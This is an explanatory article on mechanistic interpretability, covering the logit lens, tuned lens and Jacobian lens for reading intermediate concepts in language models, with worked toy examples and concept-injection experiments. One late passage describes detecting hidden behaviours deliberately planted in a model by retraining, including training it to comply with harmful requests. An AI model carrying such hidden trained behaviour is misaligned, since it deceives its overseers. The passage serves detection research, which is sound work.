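# Reading and changing a language model's answer before it is produced: concept readouts and concept injection in mid-size models

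## How a model holds a concept on the way to an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", a capable model continues with "Tokyo". Japan is the obvious intermediate step, and researchers can often find it inside the network while it computes the answer, even though the word "Japan" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

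Two families of techniques deal with such unspoken concepts. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. A concept readout turns the network's internal numbers, at one point in the computation, into a ranked list of words. In concept injection, an experimenter adds the numbers that represent a chosen concept, or replaces one concept with another, and checks how the answer changes. For example, the experimenter might replace Japan with France inside the model and see whether it then answers "Paris" to the same question.

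### From text to scores

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The sushi prompt is about nine tokens, one per word, though some vocabularies split a rarer word in two. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, the model card for one open model, lists 27 billion parameters, 64 layers, 5,120 numbers in each vector and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens.

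The nine vectors then pass through the layers one after another. Each layer has two parts. An attention block moves information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself, and much of the retrieval of facts seems to happen there. Neither part overwrites what it finds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the residual stream as a shared channel to which every component adds its output. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

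h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, which is the value of the residual stream at that layer and one position. By the formula, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Whatever layer 20 adds is therefore still there at layer 50, unless a layer in between cancels it. The activation at a middle layer can contain a lot of information that is unrelated to the next word.

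After the last layer the model needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. It gets them from the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the step compactly:

scores = W_U · norm(h(L))

L is the last layer, and "norm" rescales the activation to a standard size. For Qwen3.6-27B, the matrix contains about 1.27 billion numbers. A function called softmax then converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a token that scores two points above another is about 7.4 times as probable.

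In the sushi prompt, the model predicts the next token from the activation at the last position, the word "is". "Tokyo" gets the top score, so the model appends it and repeats the computation on the longer text. Activations have the same width at every layer, so an experimenter can also apply W_U to the activation at a middle layer. This method is called the logit lens and is the simplest of the readouts.

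### Japan is the intermediate, Tokyo the answer

Interpretability researchers call this a two-hop question. One hop leads from sushi to Japan, another from Japan to Tokyo. Japan is the intermediate concept.

Test sets for two-step questions list the intermediate concept and the answer separately. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the country containing Munich is", where Germany is the intermediate and Berlin is the answer; half of them are about American states. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) has a set of 20 chains, including "What is the currency of the country where Tokyo is located?", where Japan is the intermediate and the yen is the answer. A concept's role depends on the question. Tokyo is part of the question here, but it would be the answer in a question about Japan's capital.

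A good test question has an intermediate concept that can't be confused with the answer. Asking for the capital of the country containing Cancun doesn't work well, because the intermediate is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City. A readout that shows "Mexico" above the last word might reflect either the intermediate or the first word of the answer.

The sushi question is also flawed, because sushi probably originated in Southeast Asia or southern China and reached Japan by the eighth century at the latest, according to the Japan Foundation. The question is still good enough for tracing a computation, since a model has probably learned from its training text to associate sushi with Japan.

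A model may not have to pass through the intermediate concept "Japan" at all. It could conceivably combine a general association with Japan, picked up from "sushi", with the information that the text wants a capital, and get to "Tokyo" directly. Both hops would then happen in parallel, and "Japan" would be a by-product. This can only be settled by experiment, and part of the evidence is the order in which the steps happen.

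### Two meanings of "before"

That a model has Japan "before" it has Tokyo can mean two quite different things.

"On the way" can refer to depth. Qwen3.6-27B runs through 64 layers to produce a single token. At the position of "is", Japan might top the readout in the middle layers and Tokyo only near the end, with no text produced in between. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper, gives a clear example from the company's Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt was "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At the last position, 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 followed about 8% of the model's depth later, and the answer, 49, appeared only in the final layers.

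The same paper tested the order on factual questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experimenters replaced either the intermediate or the answer with an alternative at different depths. Replacing the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than replacing the answer. This counts against the shortcut described above, at least for Claude, because the two replacements should have worked at the same depth if the vector for Japan worked only because it contained a little of the vector for Tokyo.

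A model can also hold a concept several tokens before it writes the word. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already readable at the start of that second line. When the experimenters replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the model had also changed the word before the rhyme to fit the new ending.

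Finding a concept at an earlier token leaves more time to intervene than finding it at an earlier layer, because several more words can appear before the model acts on the concept. When the concept is found at an earlier layer, only a fraction of one step remains, so any intervention has to happen while that step is running.

### Recall that runs ahead of the question

The best-studied case of factual recall involves both senses of "before". Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model answers "basketball". Most of the computation that looks up the sport happens at the token "Jordan", before the model reaches "of" and has to give the answer.

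The steps are fairly clear in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. The first two attention layers copy "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so that one activation represents both names. The next few MLP layers retrieve what the model has stored about this person. After layer 6, a simple linear measurement on the activation at "Jordan" gives the sport. In the middle and late layers, attention blocks at the position of "of" copy that information from "Jordan" and pass it on towards the scores.

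At the "Jordan" position, the model has no access to the later words "plays the sport of", because attention runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. Basketball is therefore activated along with Chicago and other facts about Jordan, any of which could be relevant later in the text. Some of the attention blocks that retrieve the sport do so even when the prompt is about something else. A concept can thus be present, and even reach the last position, without being needed to answer the question.

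How the MLP layers perform the lookup is less clear. Attempts to explain the lookup neuron by neuron in Pythia largely failed, perhaps because a table of memorised facts has little structure to discover. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) built MLPs that store facts by direct calculation, without training. These MLPs work for factual recall inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. This shows that MLP layers can perform the lookup, but not that a trained model does it in the same way.

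In the sushi question, unlike the Jordan prompt, the request ("The capital of the country where") comes first, so the model has already processed it when it reaches "sushi". If "Japan" appears in the readout at that position, it could be because sushi always brings it up or because the earlier words call for a country. Reordering the sentence as "Sushi originated in a country whose capital is" would rule out the second explanation at the word "sushi". Two-hop recall may also work differently from one-hop recall, since the model has to use the result of one lookup to start another.

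### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that one can recognise across different contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Work on readouts and injection mostly assumes that a concept, such as Japan, corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space, the space of all values an activation (here, a list of 5,120 numbers) can take. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis.

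Suppose v is a vector of length one that points in the Japan direction. The inner product of v with an activation h then measures how strongly h represents Japan. If the inner product is 3, adding 2v to h raises it to 5. Readout and injection use the same vector, so a method that finds directions for readouts can also supply them for injection.

Treating concepts as directions has a built-in source of error. Models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. If the unit vectors for Japan and Korea have a cosine of 0.1, adding twice the Japan vector also raises the reading for Korea by 0.2. One overlap of this size hardly matters, but with thousands of concepts in the same space, a strong injection also changes the readings for many concepts besides its target.

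The strong version of the assumption is that every activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, with nothing important left over. The weak version is only that some concepts have directions. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces, and they conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. An experiment on Japan and Tokyo needs only the weak version, provided it holds for those two concepts. The experiment doesn't require a single neuron to represent Japan. A direction that works also doesn't have to be the only one or capture the whole concept. For example, an experimenter may find a direction that makes a model refuse requests and still miss other structures involved in refusal.

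*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, sets three conditions for claiming that a vector represents a concept: a way to identify the representation, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the same representation is used in different contexts. A list of suggestive words meets only the first condition, so it is not enough to justify labeling a vector with a concept.

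### Why mid-size open models

"Mid-size" here means an open-weight model of about 7 to 70 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download those of an open-weight model. Qwen3.6-27B is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to NVIDIA's page for its compressed version (NVIDIA, 2026). Someone who has the weights can stop the computation at any layer, copy the activation, alter it and run the remaining layers. Makers of closed models usually give outsiders only the final text.

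Memory largely sets the upper limit on model size. A model's weights take up the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, usually two. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 14 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card with 24, according to indepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference*. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes, or two data-centre cards of 80 gigabytes each. Qwen3.6-27B needs 54 gigabytes, which fits on one of those cards. The activations take additional memory. Rounding the weights to half a byte each reduces the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 gigabytes, but slightly changes the activations being studied.

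The model must also be able to answer the two-hop question without writing out its reasoning. Otherwise, there is no unwritten intermediate concept to look for.

Several of the decisive experiments were done on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude's weights are closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude and can only try the same method on an open model. An intervention that works on one model may fail on another, so a result on Claude is only a reason to run the experiment on a mid-size model.

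### Four claims to keep apart

Suppose a readout of the sushi prompt shows "Japan" in the middle layers. Someone who then says the model "is thinking of Japan" could be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a concept such as Japan is readable, meaning that some method can extract it from the model's activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares a concept that is merely readable to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

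Changing the concept a model holds can change its answer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When an experimenter replaces the concept "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answers 6, so the later layers evidently use that concept to produce the answer.

A concept that is readable in a model can affect its answer on one task but not on another. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish with various tasks, and the concept "Spanish" was readable in the model for all of them. After they replaced this concept with "French", Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

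A stronger claim is that the answer requires the concept. Changing the answer by swapping Japan for another concept doesn't establish this, because the model may have a second route to Tokyo that the swap didn't affect. The natural test is to remove Japan without replacing it and see whether the model still answers Tokyo. But Tokyo can disappear because the removal damaged something else the model needs, and it can remain because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for what is missing.

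The last claim is that the concept can be steered reliably, so that a chosen change produces the intended answer nearly every time, for many concepts and phrasings, without damaging the rest of the output. One striking example is weak evidence for this. When Anthropic's researchers made the same kind of exchange in 192 trials on Claude, with countries, months, animals and number words, the intended answer ranked first in 76. Barez and colleagues make the general point that finding a mechanism and confirming by experiment that it has a causal role does not guarantee control over the behaviour it helps to produce.

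## The logit lens: reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist named the logit lens in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, after trying it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In full, the readout at layer ℓ is:

readout(ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ)))

A logit is a token's score before softmax turns it into a probability.

The lens's top token is the one the model would rank highest if the layers above ℓ added nothing. The method needs no training or labelled examples, and it takes one matrix multiplication per activation.

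In the 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found a rough sequence in the layers' guesses. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech or tone, and layers after those gave better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" and a later one was "oregressive", the correct ending of "autoregressive". A commenter pointed out that a paper on BERT, an older type of language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier.

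### Three candidates at three layers

A toy model with three-number activations and a three-token vocabulary shows the arithmetic. The rows of W_U are (1, 0, 0) for "the", (0, 1, 0) for "Japan" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "Tokyo". A token's score is the inner product of its row with the activation. The activations below are for the word "is" at the end of the sushi prompt. They all have length 5, the toy model's standard size, so the rescaling doesn't change them.

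| Layer | Activation | Scores: the, Japan, Tokyo | Probabilities: the, Japan, Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (4, 3, 0) | 4.0, 3.0, 1.8 | 67.6%, 24.9%, 7.5% |
| Middle | (3, 4, 0) | 3.0, 4.0, 2.4 | 23.4%, 63.7%, 12.9% |
| Late | (0, 3, 4) | 0.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 0.6%, 11.8%, 87.6% |

The top token changes from "the" at the early layer to "Japan" at the middle layer and "Tokyo" at the late layer. At the middle layer, Tokyo's score of 2.4 comes entirely from the overlap between its row and Japan's, because the third number is still zero. A readout that lists Tokyo at that layer therefore doesn't prove that the model has already computed Tokyo as the answer. Japan has the same score at the late layer as at the early one but half the probability, because a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' scores.

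*J-Space* reports a similar pattern in a real model, Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer open model from Google, given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower of the inspected layers gave filler words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" followed at layer 29. The intermediate concept was therefore readable only in about the last quarter of the model, shortly before the answer.

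### Llama-2-7B and the capital of Germany

In July 2023, a participant in a summer research programme on AI alignment applied the logit lens to Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The resulting post, *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, is an early example of using a readout from a mid-size model to decide where to inject a concept. The author decoded each layer's full output, as well as the separate outputs of its attention block and MLP.

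The main prompt was "The capital of Germany is". At the last position, the top token in the first layer was "nt", as in "isn't", so at that depth the model was doing little more than predicting which token usually follows "is". By layer 11 the readout included "Metropol" and "град", which the author took as words for "city" in other languages. Relevant context in English appeared at layer 14. At layer 19, the readout included both "Capital" and "Germany", and "Berlin" began to appear. Berlin's probability rose from under 1 percent to 96 percent over layers 20 to 24, then fell somewhat as other reasonable continuations, such as "a", "home" and "located", became more likely.

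This is a one-hop question. The prompt names Germany, so finding it at the word "is" shows that attention has carried it there, not that the model has inferred something the prompt doesn't name.

The author then tried to change the capital that the model named. The author ran the model on the text "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" and mixed the resulting attention outputs, with a scaling factor of 0.7, into the attention output for the Germany prompt. Mixing them in at layer 13 produced "The capital of Germany is the most popular city in the world". At layer 14, the model wrote that the capital of Germany is "the city of Paris" and, with the injection still running, also named Paris as the capital of France and of the United States. The word "France" was not in the injected text, but it now appeared in the layer-19 readout next to "Germany" and "Capital".

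The author concluded that a readout helps to find the best layer for an injection, since layer 14 was also where the English context first became visible, but two sentences are weak evidence for this. The author also apparently injected each set of attention outputs at the layer it came from, so the two runs differed in what was injected as well as where. The result for the American capital is another reason for doubt, because the injection seems to have pushed the model towards Paris whatever country the sentence named.

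Other prompts gave similar results. Given a sentence about where artificial intelligence will have an impact, the unaltered model continued with "healthcare". Mixing in "bananas" at layer 14 changed the continuation to agriculture, "juggling, circus" changed it to entertainment, and "boxing, wrestling" changed it to sports.

The study was informal. The author used single prompts, chose the factor of 0.7 by trial and error, and reported neither a success rate nor a control, such as a random vector of the same size. One reader at first failed to reproduce the numbers, then succeeded after adding a normalisation step. This confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the result generalises. Later studies have kept the approach of reading first and injecting second, but have had to add the missing controls.

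### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens relies on Japan having the same direction at layer 18 as at the last layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the final layers have to match W_U. Earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next steps of the computation.

Suppose the toy model's middle layer stored Japan in the third number instead of the second, making the activation (3, 0, 4). The scores would be 3.0 for "the", 0.0 for "Japan" and 3.2 for "Tokyo". The activation would represent Japan as strongly as before, and a later layer could move that value back to the second number, but the readout would rank "Tokyo" first and "Japan" last.

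The lens works for two reasons, according to nostalgebraist. Each layer adds to what it receives, so it can easily leave a vector in place. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. These reasons make it likely, but not certain, that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, measured the mismatch in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-4B. For 203 words, they compared the word's row in W_U with the direction used by the Jacobian lens, which is the direction that most raises the word's output score, averaged over many texts. The two were almost perpendicular at layer 8, with a cosine of 0.06. The cosine rose to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33.

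They also added a word's W_U row to the activation at the last position, scaled to the activation's length. From layers 6 to 8 onwards, this made the word the model's top prediction in at least 90 percent of cases. A signal in output coordinates therefore persists through most of the network. The logit lens has trouble before the late layers because the model doesn't keep its own intermediate concepts in those coordinates until then.

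The lens fails almost completely on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two other open models, the top token was often the input token itself. On the sushi prompt, such a readout would show "is" above the word "is".

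They also measured the lens's bias by averaging the probability it gave each vocabulary token over many positions in ordinary text, then comparing that with the same average for the model's real output. The two averages should roughly agree. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

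A word that recurs in early readouts may reflect a bias in the lens rather than the model's own prediction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes models as first promoting very common tokens in early layers, as statistical guesses made with little context, and then revising them heavily. The fillers in the Gemma readout fit that description, but a biased lens could produce a similar list.

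### The tuned lens learns a correction

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a translation from each layer's coordinates into those of the last layer:

tuned readout(ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

A(ℓ) is a square matrix that can rotate and stretch the activation. The vector b(ℓ) represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. For a model as wide as Qwen3.6-27B, each matrix would contain about 26 million numbers, roughly 2 percent as many as a separate unembedding for that layer. Training adjusts A and b to bring the readout closer to the model's final output on the same text, while the model itself stays frozen. A starts as the identity matrix, and training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in total.

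The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens, and with less bias, in models of up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also found that directions that strongly influenced the tuned readout tended to strongly influence the model, so the lens picks up things the model uses.

For two-hop questions, however, the training target is wrong. It rewards the lens for predicting "Tokyo" even at a layer where the model has only reached the intermediate answer, "Japan". In the toy example, the middle-layer readout with "Japan" on top would incur a penalty of 1.46 (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the final probabilities, in natural-log units), while a readout that already matched the late layer would incur none. Training will therefore hide the intermediate answer wherever it can find a mapping that predicts the final answer from it.

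Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this in Claude. One prompt had Mars as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 percent of the model's depth onwards, and Mars appeared lower in the list, if at all. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before 58 percent depth, then Mars, and then "red". Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those concepts than the logit lens did. In roughly the first third of Claude, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came entirely from the constant b, which is the same for every input.

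Researchers still use it for such questions. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses tuned lenses for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to detect the intermediate entity of two-hop questions. It searches every layer because the depth at which the entity is most visible varies between questions and models. Finding Japan in such a search is evidence that the model computed it, but the model may have computed it even if the search doesn't find it.

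### What a top-ranked token at layer 18 means

Suppose "Japan" ranks first in the logit-lens readout at layer 18 of a mid-size model. Strictly, this means the rescaled activation has a larger inner product with Japan's row of W_U than with any other row. The margin may be tiny, and because the vocabulary is so large, a word can rank first with a probability of 1 percent.

The model may not write "Japan" even if that token ranks highest in a middle layer. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that later layers may overwrite it. To answer a two-hop question with "Tokyo", the model must rank "Tokyo" above "Japan" by the last layer. The model may therefore still have used the concept of Japan even if "Japan" disappears from the readout.

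A top rank also doesn't show that the concept matters to the answer. In the 2023 study of Llama-2-7B, the attention output at layer 24 contained "Hawaii" when the model was given "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", but the model continued with remarks about eating pineapples fresh and using them in cooking and drinks. That layer tended to produce countries and places whether or not they were relevant to the text.

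Information the model needs can also rank low at the position where the model makes its prediction, yet be readable at another. One of nostalgebraist's tests repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 had to supply the second "plasma". It did so correctly, but at the position of the prediction the word stayed far down the list until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the word remained unusually visible through the layers, so the model may have retrieved it from there in a late layer.

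Lincroft and colleagues tested one layer-20 readout directly. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the readout at "Tower" ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied the whole activation into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from Rome to Paris. The activation evidently contained enough to redirect the answer, even though "Paris" was only third in the readout. Because they copied the whole activation, the experiment doesn't show whether France, Paris or something without a readable name caused the change.

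### How researchers use it in 2026

Researchers still often try the logit lens first, because it works on any open model without preparation. *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025) provides a toolkit that automates it for the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. Anthropic's researchers developed the Jacobian lens as a correction, but they still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

Published studies now tend to use the logit lens alongside another lens and count hits by a fixed rule. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, uses both to check whether an agent still represents the unnamed intermediate entity of its original premise. An entity counts as found if the first token of one of its words is among the top 100, which is less than 0.1 percent of the vocabulary. The score subtracts the hit rate for a control entity, because a search through dozens of layers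 for a word chosen in advance will sometimes succeed by chance.

The logit lens can also help show what further training has done to a model. In the Activation Difference Lens, researchers run the original and retrained models on the same unrelated text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and apply the logit lens to the average difference. For a model secretly trained to talk about whales, the resulting list of words should include "whale". Petrowitsch and colleagues planted such hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B and replaced the logit lens with the Jacobian lens. The hidden topic or fixed reply moved up the list, but the words associated with training to comply with harmful requests did not.

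The method also works as a teaching tool. Lincroft and colleagues had thirteen philosophy graduate students use it on Llama-3.1-8B. One student tested for gender stereotypes with the prompt "king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and found that "steward" ranked high in several places before the prediction became "co", presumably the start of "copilot", but was unsure how to draw a general conclusion from this. Another called the lens "only a partial view", and several asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens displays.

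Whether the newer Jacobian lens should replace the logit lens depends partly on the model. The reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, who replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, prefers the Jacobian lens because it takes fairly little compute to prepare. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

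## The Jacobian lens: reading what a state disposes the model to say

The logit lens misreads middle layers because it treats their coordinates as those of the last layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by estimating how the remaining layers transform an activation on average, then applying that transformation before the unembedding. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscience proposal that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

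### From a nudge to a matrix

Suppose an experimenter runs Qwen3.6-27B on the sushi prompt and, at layer 20, adds 0.01 to one of the 5,120 numbers in the activation at "sushi". This changes the last layer's activation at "sushi" and, because attention carries information forward, at every later position too. If one number in the last layer's activation rises by 0.02, its sensitivity to the layer-20 number is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.

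A Jacobian is the table of all such sensitivities, here with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. It captures the first-order effect, meaning the part of the change that is proportional to the nudge. Each Jacobian belongs to one passage of text and one pair of positions: t, where the nudge happens, and t′, where its effect appears. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over all pairs in which t′ is the same as t or later, and over 1,000 passages that resemble the model's training text:

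J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over passages, t, and t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by that layer's matrix and treats the result as if it came from the last layer:

readout(ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that the later layers, on average, pass a nudge through unchanged. This is nearly true in Claude's last few layers, where the two lenses agree.

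A two-dimensional example shows how they can differ at earlier layers. It ignores the rescaling and uses the identity as the unembedding, so the first number in a last-layer activation is the score for "France" and the second is the score for "Paris". The middle-layer activation is h = (0.2, 0.9). On average, the later layers rotate an activation clockwise by a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (y, −x), so J · h = (0.9, −0.2).

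| Lens | Scores: France, Paris | Probabilities: France, Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.2, 0.9 | 33%, 67% |
| J-lens | 0.9, −0.2 | 75%, 25% |

This middle layer stores France along the axis that the last layer uses for Paris, so the logit lens shows "Paris" even though the model hasn't computed it. The J-lens first applies the same quarter turn as the later layers, so it shows "France". J describes what such an activation usually leads the model to say, so the model may still answer "Paris" if this particular prompt asks for a capital.

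A J-lens readout is a list of words that an activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many kinds of text. It can include words that the model never says. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readouts included "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

### Why the lens averages over contexts

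In the sushi prompt, strengthening the Japan concept in a middle layer should make "Tokyo" more likely, because the later layers look up the capital. A Jacobian computed from this prompt alone would mix the effect of that lookup with the model's general tendency to say "Japan".

Averaging over contexts separates the two. Suppose that in each of ten contexts, a nudge along the Japan direction raises the eventual score of "Japan" by 1. It also raises one other word by 3, but a different word each time: "Tokyo" in a question about capitals, "yen" in one about currencies, and so on. The other word gains more than "Japan" in each context, but averaged over all ten, "Japan" gains 1 and each of the other words gains only 0.3.

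The same averaging can erase something the model uses. If the later layers rotated an activation 90 degrees clockwise in half of all contexts and 90 degrees anticlockwise in the other half, the two matrices would average to zero and the lens would show nothing, even though the activation had a strong effect in every context. A concept's absence from a J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

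*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls it surprising that an unspoken intermediate should be aligned with an output word at all, and offers a tentative explanation. Many parts of a network produce or use a concept such as basketball, so it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. In some contexts, the later layers only use the concept to say the word "basketball", so the direction's effect on that word appears in the average. The lens can then find the same direction in prompts where the model uses the concept for something else. A concept that only one part of the network produces and only one other part uses might not have a shared direction, and the lens could miss it.

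### Why a derivative finds France and a regression finds Paris

The tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate because it learns its matrix, as a regression would, from the outputs that follow each activation. The J-lens uses only the effects of tiny changes to the activation. According to the reviewer, a tiny change isn't enough to trigger further processing, so the lens mostly shows what is already in the activation.

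Suppose x, the amount of France in a middle layer, is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The later layers pass x on as the score for "France" and set the score for "Paris" to 1 if x is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. A regression, which fits a straight line to the observed values, gives both scores a slope of 1, so it reads Paris in the activation as strongly as France. But raising x slightly, from 1 to 1.01, raises the "France" score by 0.01 and leaves the "Paris" score unchanged. The Jacobian, which measures this sensitivity to small changes, is therefore 1 for France and 0 for Paris.

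Results on Claude fit this account. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on the six sets of prompts with known intermediates, and the J-lens recovered the most intermediates in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions but substantial on four other sets, including arithmetic and rhyme. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Next-token accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether a lens can find intermediates.

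An older method by Hernandez and colleagues also used Jacobians, but it fitted a separate map for each relation, designed to produce the related word. For example, the map for "plays the instrument" mapped "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The J-lens uses a single map per layer for all relations and words.

### Effects on later words

After "Michael Jordan", the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but "basketball" may well come up a few words later. A lens that measures only the effect on the next word would give the basketball direction little weight. The J-lens also counts the direction's effect on all later positions in the passage.

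According to the reviewer's reading of Anthropic's tests, this accounts for most of the advantage in the scores. Versions of the J-lens restricted to the present position beat the logit lens only slightly. The tests may understate what those versions can do, because an intermediate counts as found if it appears at any layer. A lens therefore scores no higher for finding Japan ten layers before the logit lens does.

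*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results on Qwen3-8B. The researchers built one lens only from effects on the present position and another only from effects on later positions. They then counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate was among the top ten tokens.

| Effects included | Two-hop questions | Average of six tasks |
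|---|---|---|
| Present and later positions | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| Present position only | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 16.8 | 15.0 |

On two-hop questions, the lens built only from effects on later positions matched the full lens, while the present-only lens had a count one fifth lower. But across all six tasks, the present-only lens did better than the later-only one. Leaving out the present position reduced the count most on arithmetic, from 12.8 to 6.2. The count is a rough measure, because a lens that lists "Japan" at more places gets a higher count whether or not the model is using Japan there.

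### A direction for every token

The lens can score a single word without ranking the whole vocabulary. Each row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ) is one token's J-lens vector at layer ℓ. In the toy example, the J-lens vectors for France and Paris are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their inner products with h are 0.9 and −0.2, the same scores as before.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the score with the final rescaling included:

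score(w) = ⟨Jᵀ Γᵀ u_w, h⟩ / r(J · h)

Here u_w is the row of W_U for token w, Γ contains the learned weights of the final rescaling, and r is the overall size of J · h. Because r is the same for every token, it affects the probabilities but not the ranking.

These vectors are also concept vectors, so an experimenter can use them for injection or for a coordinate swap. For reading, they make it possible to check a short list of concepts with little compute. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the method's computing requirements, points out that the scores for such a list should be left raw, not converted to percentages with softmax. If the list contains only words about violence, softmax will divide 100 percent among them even when the user has asked about the weather.

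A ranked list is also often repetitive, because related tokens have similar vectors. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contained "French", with the vector (−0.28, 0.96). It would score 0.81, just behind "France" at 0.9, but add nothing new. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also use a sparse decomposition, which approximates the activation as a weighted sum of a few J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. In the example, subtracting 0.9 times the "France" vector leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0). Both "French" and "Paris" have negative inner products with that remainder, so the decomposition contains only "France".

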